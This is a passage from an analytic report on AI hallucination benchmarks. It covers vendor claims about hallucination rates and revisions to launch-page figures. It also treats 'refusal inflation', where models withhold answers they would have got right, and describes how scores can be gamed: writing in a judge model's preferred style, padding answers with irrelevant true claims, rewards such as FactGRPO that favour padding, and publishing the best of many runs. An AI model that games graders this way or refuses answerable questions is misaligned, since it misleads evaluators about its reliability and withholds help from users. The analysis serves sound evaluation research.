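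xAI's product page, *Grok 4.20*, advertises "the lowest hallucination rate on the market" and promises "consistently precise and truthful responses". It gives no test, figure or date. The claim closely matches the record from AA-Omniscience, so it is probably based on that test, but xAI doesn't confirm this.

The 22% comes from difficult closed-book questions, so it is weak evidence of how often Grok makes errors when summarizing a contract or searching the web. xAI uses the same sentence on a second page, *Grok 4.20 (Non-Reasoning)*, for a version that answers without reasoning first. On the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues had online in late April, the two lowest hallucination rates, 17% and 22%, belonged to reasoning versions of Grok 4.20, so the non-reasoning version could not have had the lowest rate. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro was third at 25%. No version of Grok was in the top three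 by net score.

Resellers then repeated the claim. The *xAI* listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, uses xAI's wording but misspells "adherence" as "adherance" in the next phrase. The *Grok 4.20* page on Pickaxe, a site for building AI products, has the same misspelling, so either one site copied the other or both copied an earlier text from xAI. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page lists only "extremely low hallucination rates". Google sells its Gemini models on the same platform, so it had an obvious reason to avoid calling a competitor the best.

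When marketing blogs repeated the number, they could reverse what Artificial Analysis had found. Digital Applied's *Grok 4.20 Full Release* (2026) advertises the "lowest hallucination rate at 78%". A reader who took this literally would think the model made errors more than three times as often as it did.

The product pages are good evidence that xAI sees a low hallucination rate as a selling point, and that customers see the claim where they choose a model. They don't show how xAI trained Grok or whether the claim increased sales. On Pickaxe, Grok 4.20 ranked 94th of 134 models by popularity, but its price and overall performance could easily explain that. The claim can also become false when a competitor's model achieves a lower rate, and by November Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%.

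### GPT-6 Astra's changing hallucination rate

A developer can also advertise a hallucination rate from its own test. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and changed the figure twice in just over a day. Forlini compared archived copies of the launch page.

| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
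| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

OpenAI put the page online shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and published it again later that afternoon. The company would not tell Forlini why it had withdrawn the page, but said the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark figures. Most early readers therefore saw the lower figures. Both models' rates improved in that version, but Astra's relative advantage grew from about three times to almost five.

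An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also found the changes unsurprising, because teams are often still adjusting these settings in the last days before a launch. Chen wants companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

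Noise could explain why two runs gave different results, but a third noisy run would be unlikely to reproduce both original figures to the decimal. For the last change, OpenAI more likely went back to the earlier results. It has not explained why it had replaced them.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that rerunning tests under different conditions is quick and good for marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation had "barely any details about the evaluation" and did not give the number of test items.

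Outsiders would need the number of test items to judge whether noise is a plausible explanation. If the test had 500 items, each an independent draw, two runs of an unchanged model would differ by at least 2.2 points about one time in 20. With 5,000 items, a difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

It is also unclear what the rate measures. OpenAI calls the test an "internal hallucination benchmark" and lists it under alignment. Elsewhere on the launch page, it describes a test of "capability-hallucination", meaning a model's false claims about what it can do, and reports that Astra makes about a third as many as Sol. The headline rates of 4.2% and 12.2% have almost the same ratio, so the two are probably one test. If so, the headline rate does not measure whether Astra gets facts about the world right.

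OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models on this test, so the test could not have ranked competitors even if the figures had stayed the same. OpenAI has used internal figures for other launches too. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, it said when introducing GPT-5.5 Instant that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous version on high-stakes prompts. With an internal test, the company does not risk trailing competitors on someone else's leaderboard.

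### What developers say they train for

System cards, the safety and testing documents that companies publish with new models, are a better source than product pages for training aims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the model on many examples of how to apply its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Kalai and colleagues note that, under the Model Spec, it is better to admit uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. They also call abstaining part of humility, one of OpenAI's stated values. Together, these statements make abstaining a declared aim of OpenAI's training.

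The system card's section on hallucination mentions no public ranking. OpenAI used a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. It reports that Astra does substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings. A year earlier, OpenAI had included results on SimpleQA, its own public test, in the GPT-5 system card.

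Anthropic also measures whether its models admit uncertainty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time on a multilingual test called ECLeKTic and was wrong 12.1% of the time, the lowest error rate of the models compared. The summary also covers MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. Anthropic tracks these behaviors, but that doesn't mean it sets targets for them in training.

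Artificial Analysis hopes that developers will respond to its ranking. When it launched AA-Omniscience, it blamed existing tests for encouraging labs to build models that guess, and it released 600 of the 6,000 questions to help labs develop more reliable models. A lab can run these questions privately, as often as it likes, while a model is still in training. Labs could easily set an internal target this way, but the release doesn't show that any lab has done so.

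### Developers that write the tests

A developer that writes a test chooses what counts as good behavior and then competes on that test. OpenAI did this with SimpleQA and Google DeepMind with FACTS. The Google team's check with judge models from other companies addresses bias in the grading but not in the choice of tasks. A test can favor its developer's models without any cheating, because researchers may test the problems they have been working on, which are also the ones their models have improved at.

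The Astra launch page shows how much control a developer can have over a published comparison. It includes results from HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's own test of clinical work. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. Astra came first with 63.4%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60.9%.

On launch day, OpenAI made some revisions that went against its own interest, raising the scores of its competitors' models Claude Fable 5.1 (from 56.6% to 58.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (from 54.5% to 56.4%). Later in September, it found a misconfiguration in its health evaluations of Astra and revised those scores too. These corrections are evidence against deliberate bias, but they also show that readers of the first version saw numbers that only OpenAI could correct.

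Comparisons on other organizations' tests were no more stable. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score OpenAI published for Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and later returned to 87.8%.

Independent rankings also depend partly on developers. The Intelligence Index includes a test that Artificial Analysis built from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. Artificial Analysis runs this test on every model, which is better than letting a developer grade itself, but a company that the index ranks still helps choose the tasks. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis also partnered with Google DeepMind to launch a DeepMind test of office work with visual files.

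OpenAI may also have a conflict of interest in campaigning to give credit for abstaining. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed would have ranked GPT-5-mini, then new, above the older o4-mini, which had higher accuracy. But OpenAI did not stand to gain in every case, because its flagship GPT-5 had one of the higher hallucination rates among leading models on AA-Omniscience. The argument about guessing also rests on arithmetic that anyone can check, so OpenAI's interest is a weak reason to reject it.

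### Other reasons to reduce hallucinations

Customers would want fewer false statements even if nobody published a ranking. There is evidence that this demand affects development, because OpenAI builds a hallucination test from errors that its users flag. OpenAI also quotes business customers on its launch page, including Niko Grupen of Harvey, a legal AI company, who praises Astra for pointing out unsupported assumptions in legal work. OpenAI selected the quotation, but it at least shows what the company thinks will appeal to other buyers.

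Legal risk could have the same effect. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, where a false answer can seriously harm a user and might expose the company to a legal claim. This choice of fields is consistent with concern about lawsuits, but equally with wanting to sell to hospitals, law firms and banks.

These explanations are hard to separate because they affect one another. A buyer may start asking about hallucination after reading a ranking, and a developer may then record that interest as customer demand. A ranking may also gain readers because it measures something buyers already cared about.

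Timing sometimes shows whether a ranking could have influenced a model's training. Claude 4.5 Haiku already had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience the day the ranking opened, so Anthropic can't have trained it in response to its public standing there. GPT-5-mini also abstained on half of SimpleQA before AA-Omniscience existed. At least two large developers had therefore built models that abstain often without this ranking as an incentive.

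For models released since then, dates are less useful for identifying a developer's motives. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5, a developer could have been responding to the ranking, customers, legal risk or its own research aims, any of which would favor a model that abstains more. Internal records, such as a release checklist with a target score on AA-Omniscience or a training plan that cites customer complaints, could show which of these influenced the developer.

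## Have models started to decline more, and is that an improvement?

Some models now abstain much more than their predecessors, while others abstain less. On AA-Omniscience, Google's leading model left about 6% of questions unanswered in November 2025, and the one it released in September 2026 left about 42%. Over much of the same period, the figure for Anthropic's leading model fell from 24% to 9%.

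Most of Google's new abstentions replaced wrong answers, which helps nearly every user, but some probably replaced right ones. That would be refusal inflation, a rise in abstention that improves a ranking score while withholding answers the model would have got right. Published scores make refusal inflation plausible for a few leading models but don't demonstrate it.

### Which models abstain more

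The sharpest change is between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the two small OpenAI models from the earlier SimpleQA comparison. According to Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-mini (gpt-5-thinking-mini in their table) got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The newer model gave 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions and 49 fewer wrong ones.

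Larger models show no single trend. The table shows AA-Omniscience results for models from four developers. "Unanswered" includes the few partly correct answers, and some figures are calculated from the others using the formulas in the first section.

| Developer | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
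| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% | 42 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 65% | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 35% at most | 14% at least | 50% at least | 22% | 20 at most |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 35% | 16% | 49% | 25% | 19 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 52% | 26% | 22% | 54% | 26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
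| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 43 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 58% | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

Google started from a model that almost never abstained. Gemini 3 Pro still had the best net score of the models in DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, mainly because of its high accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash, a faster model, had a hallucination rate of 91%, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* describes it as almost always bluffing when it didn't know something.

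Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro, but its net score rose to 33 on Jackson and colleagues' April 2026 leaderboard, almost entirely because it gave fewer wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon cut errors much further, but its accuracy also fell, by 5 points according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

The trend reversed at xAI. Grok 4 was the most accurate model when AA-Omniscience launched. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* puts its accuracy at about 40%, 14 points below Gemini 3 Pro's. Grok 4.20 later had a hallucination rate of 22%, and its accuracy can't have been above about 35%, or it would have been in April's top three by net score. It therefore abstained on at least half of the questions.

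Grok 4.3 behaved much the same way, with 35% accuracy and a 25% hallucination rate. Grok 4.5 had 52% accuracy and a 54% hallucination rate. xAI had advertised Grok 4.20's hallucination rate as the lowest on the market, but it evidently didn't require every later model to keep a low rate.

The share of questions that OpenAI's models left unanswered fell from 12% to 6% and then rose to 18%. Most of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra came from a 24-point rise in the share of right answers. Claude Fable 5.1 also gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Claude Opus 4.5, and it abstains less than half as often. Opus and Fable are separate product lines, so this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison, but it does show that a developer can reach one of the highest net scores without making its best model abstain more often.

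Argon and Astra have almost the same net score, but of every 100 questions, Astra gets 13 more right and about 11 more wrong than Argon. A lawyer checking a citation or a student brainstorming essay topics probably wouldn't consider the two models nearly equal.

### Telling useful abstention from refusal inflation

A leaderboard can count how often a model abstains, but it can't show what the model would have answered. A researcher can find out by asking the same questions again and requiring an answer. The abstention was useful if that answer is wrong, but if it is right, the model had withheld a correct answer.

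The hypothetical model from the first section got 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstained on 30. The table shows two possible results of forcing it to answer those 30.

| | Forced answers right | Forced answers wrong | Net score when abstaining | Net score when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly useful abstention | 6 | 24 | 30 | 12 |
| Mostly withheld right answers | 18 | 12 | 30 | 36 |

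Abstaining raised the net score by 18 points in the first case and lowered it by 6 in the second. In both cases, AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is 40% when the model abstains and 100% when it must answer, because every response that isn't right is then wrong. A falling hallucination rate therefore doesn't show whether a model is declining mainly questions it would have gotten wrong or also many it would have answered correctly.

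Abstaining improves a model's score on a set of questions if, when forced to answer them, it would be right less often than the scoring rule's confidence threshold, which is 50% for the net score. A patient asking about drug doses may want a much higher threshold, and so may welcome abstentions that another user would consider unnecessary.

The check has some weaknesses. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets about a quarter of forced answers right, so some of the correct answers that the model seemed to withhold are lucky guesses. Forbidding abstention may also change how the model reasons. Even so, the check is much better than comparing two different models, because it holds the model's knowledge constant.

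Parts of the check already exist. Epoch AI tells models on SimpleQA Verified that wrong answers carry no penalty, which comes close to forbidding abstention. If a model also has a score under Google's own instructions, the difference in accuracy roughly shows how many right answers it withholds. As mentioned earlier, GPT-5-mini led o4-mini once the question stated the scoring rule, which is similar evidence of withheld answers. GPT-5-mini still seems to have abstained selectively on SimpleQA, since 46% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

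### Eleven models with and without abstention

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) ran the check on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, using 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In the forced version, each model reasoned step by step and had to choose an option.

In the other version, the model first listed the pieces of information it needed to answer. It then rated its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1 and answered only if the average was at least 0.9. This procedure uses only prompts and no extra training. Şenol also tried a version of it with five of the models on 300 questions from Natural Questions, which calls for short written answers.

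The table gives the averages. The last two columns apply AA-Omniscience's measures to the results.

| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, forced to answer | 87% | 13% | 0% | 100% | 74 |
| TruthfulQA, allowed to abstain | 79% | 9% | 12% | 42% | 70 |
| Natural Questions, forced to answer | 59% | 41% | 0% | 100% | 18 |
| Natural Questions, allowed to abstain | 56% | 27% | 17% | 62% | 28 |

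On TruthfulQA, the models abstained on about 100 questions each, and 69% of those abstentions withheld an answer that was right when the models were forced to answer. Abstaining at random would have withheld right answers 87% of the time, so the confidence ratings were somewhat informative. The net score still fell by 4 points, because the procedure withheld about two right answers for every error it prevented. It therefore helps only users who lose more than twice as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

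Şenol accurately presents the result as a 32% cut in wrong answers and notes that the withheld answers make the system less useful to users. A ranking by hallucination rate would show only a large improvement. This is a small example of refusal inflation, although a researcher's prompt caused it rather than a developer's training.

The two strongest known models in the group lost more right answers than average for each error they avoided. GPT-5.5 lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions to avoid about 2 wrong ones, and Claude 5 Sonnet's figures were almost the same. Both made few errors to begin with, so most of the answers they withheld were right. Lowering the confidence requirement from 0.9 to 0.5 improved the average across the eleven models to about three right answers lost for every two errors avoided.

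The same approach worked well on Natural Questions, where the models lost about 3 right answers per 100 questions but avoided about 14 wrong ones, raising the net score by 10 points. The difference is probably mostly due to difficulty, because an abstention is much more likely to replace an error when models get 41% of the questions wrong. AA-Omniscience is harder still for most models, so they should lose fewer right answers there than they would by abstaining equally often on easy questions.

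When answering TruthfulQA questions directly, a small Mistral model with 7 billion parameters got 89.1% right and GPT-5.5 got 89.0%. Models that different should not score almost the same on a test of knowledge. Flawed reference answers or leaked questions may be limiting the scores, in which case some of the errors that the models avoided weren't really errors. The Natural Questions results avoid the problem of answer options, but they cover fewer questions and models.

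### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train the model to abstain. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each question several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Ravikumar points out that if only right answers earn a reward, this process never encourages "I don't know".

An invented example with eight attempts per question illustrates the effect of changing the reward. On a hard question, the model gives one right answer and five wrong ones, and abstains twice. On an easier question, it gives five right answers and two wrong ones, and abstains once. The table shows how far an abstention's reward is above or below the average for the eight attempts at each question.

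| Reward for a wrong answer | Hard question | Easier question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| −1 | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| −4 | +2.375 | +0.375 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, training discourages abstention on both questions. With a penalty of 1, it encourages abstention on the hard question and discourages it on the easier one, which is what most people would want. With a penalty of 4, it encourages abstention on both, even though the model is right on five of its seven attempts at the easier question. Refusal inflation can therefore come from a training rule that works as designed but penalizes wrong answers more than users would choose.

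Several teams have trained models with rewards that distinguish right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Ravikumar cites TruthRL, a method developed by Wei and colleagues (2025), and work by Zhai and colleagues and by Ralethe and Buys. These experiments show that developers can change how often a model abstains, but Ravikumar expects such methods to remain isolated unless leaderboards also reward abstention.

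Training can make models worse at tasks the test doesn't cover. According to Ravikumar, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models invent tool use by giving them tasks for which no suitable tool was available. The right response was to say so. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made the models more likely to call a tool anyway, even when the training consisted only of school mathematics problems with no tools in them.

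Yin and colleagues then tried to stop the models from inventing tools. Instructing them not to in the prompt helped only slightly. DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, reduced the invented tool calls but also made the model less useful. Refusal inflation would also make models less useful, although in a different task.

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, uses 20 datasets to measure more broadly whether models abstain when they should. As mentioned earlier, reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%, and the drop extended to subjects on which developers had explicitly trained the models. When a question left out information needed to answer it, the models used their extra reasoning to make that information up. The average comes from two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence of how the newest ones behave.

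Both results concern the habit of answering, which clearly spreads from one task to another. It is less clear whether a habit of abstaining does too. Some models abstain even on tests that give them no reason to. On FACTS Parametric, whose headline measure is accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. GPT-5 left about the same share unanswered on AA-Omniscience, even though the instructions there encourage abstention and the questions are harder for it. Its tendency to abstain seems fairly fixed across tests.

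Google's newest models show little sign of abstaining too often. Artificial Analysis ranked Argon first on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks across several software products, with 78%. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, came first on both AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, the latter of which gives no credit for abstaining (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)). A model that abstained indiscriminately would be unlikely to lead both. Carbon may abstain mainly where the instructions encourage it, or it may answer enough questions correctly to lead HLE-Diamond despite its abstentions.

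### MiniCPM5-1B and the 1% hallucination rate

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' online AA-Omniscience leaderboard, at 1%. It is tiny by current standards, with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. G9v3-3B came second at 12%, and G9v3-39A5B came third at 13%. None of these models ranked in the top three for accuracy or net score.

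A rate of 1% means that the model gave wrong answers to at most about one question in 100, but it could also have given very few right answers. For example, a model that got 3 questions right and 1 wrong, and abstained on 96, would have a rate of 1%. MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy was probably low, because small models can store fewer obscure facts. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's early lead in accuracy might have come partly from its size.

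If so, MiniCPM5-1B isn't a good example of refusal inflation, because it would probably get nearly everything wrong if forced to answer, leaving few right answers to withhold. Kalai and colleagues note that it may be easier for a small model to identify its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B may be well calibrated and still be nearly useless as a source of facts.

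The model is not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1 of the test, which Artificial Analysis lists as Argon, Carbon and Command A+ (14%). Neither are the two G9v3 models, although their September rates would have put them ahead of Command A+. Artificial Analysis probably either didn't rerun these three small models or left them out of the comparison. All three may instead have done worse on the new questions, but that would be a coincidence. Which model ranks first therefore depends partly on which models the publisher includes.

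When Argon came out, Artificial Analysis called its 15% hallucination rate the lowest among models scoring at least 45 on the Intelligence Index. That cutoff was sensible because it excluded very small models, which a table sorted by hallucination rate alone would include.

In early 2026, the Artificial Analysis page showed hallucination rates of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus, which were almost certainly errors. A model with no wrong answers has a net score equal to its accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus had led the ranking at launch with a net score of 4.8, so a true rate of 0% would have meant that it answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly.

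### Are leading models withholding right answers?

Gemini 4 Argon is the most likely case of refusal inflation among leading models. Its accuracy was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though it scored 23 points higher on the Intelligence Index. It also left about 20 more questions per 100 unanswered. If Argon knows at least as much as the older model, it could have answered at least 5 of those 20 correctly.

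That assumption may be wrong. The Intelligence Index includes a lot of coding and office work, and a model can improve at both while storing fewer obscure facts. For example, Argon could be a smaller model than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% with the October revision of the test, while other models' rates changed little. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that net scores on the revised questions were 2 points lower on average, so the test hadn't become easier overall. But the revision removed or corrected ambiguous and faulty questions. A model loses a point for a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong, and flawed questions could account for many of the errors of a model that makes so few.

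Argon's accuracy on the revised test was at most about 49%. Its hallucination rate was 4%, so with higher accuracy it would have had a net score above 46 and ranked in the top three, which it did not. It therefore got about 2% of the questions wrong and left at least about half unanswered.

Google announced Carbon four weeks after Artificial Analysis published its results for Argon. Carbon got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports the higher hallucination rate as one of Carbon's weaknesses. But Carbon answered at least 12 more questions in every 100 than Argon did, with at least 10 more right answers and only 2 or 3 more wrong ones.

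If Argon could have given the same answers, it was abstaining on questions where it had about a four-in-five chance of being right. That is far too cautious under the net score, and would suit only users who lose at least four times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Franzen adds that Google charges the same introductory price for both models, which is weak evidence that they are similar in size. Carbon may still know more than Argon, and Artificial Analysis credits it with leading results on knowledge.

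The two latest Grok models in the table raise the same question. Grok 4.5 answered about 27 more questions per 100 than Grok 4.3, giving 17 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. If Grok 4.3 could already have given those answers, it was declining questions it would have got right 63% of the time, and xAI improved the model by making it decline less. If Grok 4.3 could not have given the right ones, it may have been right to decline. In either case, Grok 4.3 is better for users whose loss from a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times their gain from a right one.

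A model that leaves 42% of a test unanswered would almost certainly have got a few of those questions right, and a few are enough to meet the strict definition of refusal inflation. Abstention is much less likely to have made leading models worse for most people. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Argon gave 5 fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 14 fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement for anyone who minds an error more than about a third as much as they value a right answer. The case that Anthropic's models show refusal inflation is weak, because the newer one abstains less.

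The forced-answer check would directly measure how many correct answers a model withholds. Z.ai's GLM-5 is an easy place to start because anyone can download it. GLM-5 should abstain on about 290 of the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis published with the first version of the test. Forcing it to answer those would show what share it could have got right, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

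## How can a score rise without the model becoming more reliable?

A model's hallucination score can rise without the model becoming more reliable if the model learns a style that the grader prefers or surrounds its errors with true but irrelevant claims. A developer can also test many versions and publish only the best result, or report the score from a slow, expensive reasoning setting that few customers use. The best evidence comes from training experiments on small models and from a ranking decided by user votes. It suggests that these methods could plausibly work on hallucination rankings, but it doesn't show that any developer has used them to rank higher.

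### Writing for the judge model

Judge models make mistakes, and training can teach a model to benefit from them. When a developer uses a judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, some replies score higher because they are more accurate, and others because the judge tends to favor their style. Training reinforces the style as well as the accuracy.

On Vectara's board, a short summary has fewer chances to fail. Copying is even safer, because an article almost always supports its own sentences. Vectara caps the length of summaries but sets no minimum, and it doesn't score whether a summary covers the main points. A model summarizing the chip manual could copy one sentence about what happens when the first boot mode fails. That summary would very probably pass, but an engineer would learn little from it about how to set the pins.

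Any developer can practice against HHEM, because Vectara sells access to it. Readers can look for unusually short summaries, since the leaderboard lists each model's average summary length. Only Vectara can check whether summaries copy text from the articles, because the articles are private. It is unknown whether the leading models copy more than the others.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers explain that they built their second board, which uses a different judge, because of the limits of existing hallucination detectors. A model tuned to HHEM would probably lose some of its advantage there, although the second board also includes other tasks, such as answering questions.

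A better check keeps the test and changes only the judge. Artificial Analysis (2026) came close in August, when it replaced AA-Omniscience's judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. It also changed the judges of two other tests in its Intelligence Index. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2.

This is only weak evidence that no model depended on the old judge. AA-Omniscience made up 12% of the index at the time, so a 5-point fall in a model's accuracy would have lowered its index score by only 0.4 points. The test also requires short factual answers, which leave little room for style, so it is harder to exploit than grounded tests with long answers.

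### Padding with true claims

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, four of them false, so its precision (the share of claims that are supported) is 60%. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims, precision rises to 80%, but the answer still contains the four false claims and is twice as long.

Padding an answer with safe claims works only on tests that score the share of claims that are false. HalluHard mostly does this, and it checks only a sample of claims, so adding safe ones would make the grader less likely to draw a false one. Each added claim would need a real source that supports it, but a model could cite a famous paper for a well-known fact. Padding is a bad strategy on Vectara's board and FACTS Grounding because one unsupported claim fails the whole response.

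Some tests correct for length. Artificial Analysis, for example, reports length-adjusted scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations.

### Five training methods on the same test

The most detailed evidence on both style and padding comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers, who work at three universities and the fact-checking company Factiverse, retested five published methods for training models to be more factual.

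The researchers first tried to reproduce each method's published results, and none reproduced in full. FLAME's inventors, for example, had reported that it improved factuality without reducing helpfulness. In the reproduction, it did improve factuality, but it won only 38% of helpfulness comparisons with a conventionally trained model, against a published 51%.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the same tests on the resulting models. For long answers, an automatic grader called VeriScore split each response into claims and checked each one against ten web search results. The researchers also recalculated precision after a judge model removed supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

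| Training method | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Same, irrelevant claims removed | Precision, general instructions | Same, irrelevant claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
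| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because its answers contain very few claims, an average of 0.6, of which 0.4 are supported. Its reward accepts any answer that appears within the reference answer, so one correct word is enough. FAITH got 17% right on TruthfulQA, compared with 42% for the untrained model.

FAITH's score on general instructions depends almost entirely on how the researchers treated answers with no claims that VeriScore can check. Most of FAITH's answers there are of this kind, and the researchers gave them a precision of zero. Leaving them out raises FAITH's precision from 10%, the lowest in the table, to 78%, the highest.

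A ranking can counter this kind of brevity by also measuring recall, which here means the number of supported claims divided by a target number, capped at 1. With a target of 20 claims for biographies, FAITH's recall is only 2%, so it ranks last when precision and recall are combined. But the combined score depends on the target, and setting the target from a different group of models changed the score by more than 10 points for identical answers.

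KnowRL had the opposite problem. Its reward was designed for short questions and combines points for format, a correct final answer and factual support. On open-ended prompts, the model never produced the expected format tags. The factual check looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which these prompts don't provide. KnowRL's biographies grew slightly longer, and their precision fell by 7 points.

FactGRPO's reward is the clearest example of a score that rises when an answer is padded. Its main term is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number supported. An answer with 3 of 5 claims supported scores 0.50 and one with 12 of 20 scores 0.57, although both have a precision of 60%. Adding ten irrelevant true claims to an answer with 6 of 10 supported would raise this term from 0.55 to 0.76. The full reward also includes a relevance score from a judge model, but Amatya and colleagues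 found that it had little influence, and the reward still rose with the number of irrelevant true claims.

On general instructions, FactGRPO had the highest precision, about half a point above the untrained model. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision by 15 points, more than for any other method, and left it 2 points below the untrained model. Neither difference from the untrained model is statistically significant, but the reversal shows how padding could change a close ranking.

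It is less clear whether the reward taught the model to pad its answers. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant true claims, the lowest share among the methods that wrote full answers. Removing those claims also lowered FactGRPO's score on biographies less than it lowered the others', and FactGRPO still had a small but significant gain over the untrained model.

Each method also starts by training the model on example answers, before the main stage that applies a reward or preference data. On short questions, the main stage changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points for any method. Amatya and colleagues think the example answers had already fixed the length and format. So some of the odd behavior may come from the examples rather than the rewards. The study provides convincing evidence that the rewards can favor the wrong things, but much weaker evidence that they changed the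 models.

Changing the grader affected scores more than the training did. Switching judges changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered measured precision by about 20 points and changed how the methods ranked.

Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand and found that VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model could therefore raise its precision without making fewer errors, by choosing facts that are easy to find online. The judge that removed irrelevant claims was also too strict, so the true effect of padding is probably smaller than in the table.

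The study used one small model and trained each method once, with less training than the original teams used. FactGRPO, for instance, got a tenth of its published training. Large developers have bigger models and better graders, so they may avoid these failures, but they still face the same basic problem of measuring factuality automatically, millions of times, to compute the reward.

### Publishing the best of many versions

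Every test result includes some luck. If a developer tests ten equally reliable versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will probably overstate the model's reliability, even though every run was fair.

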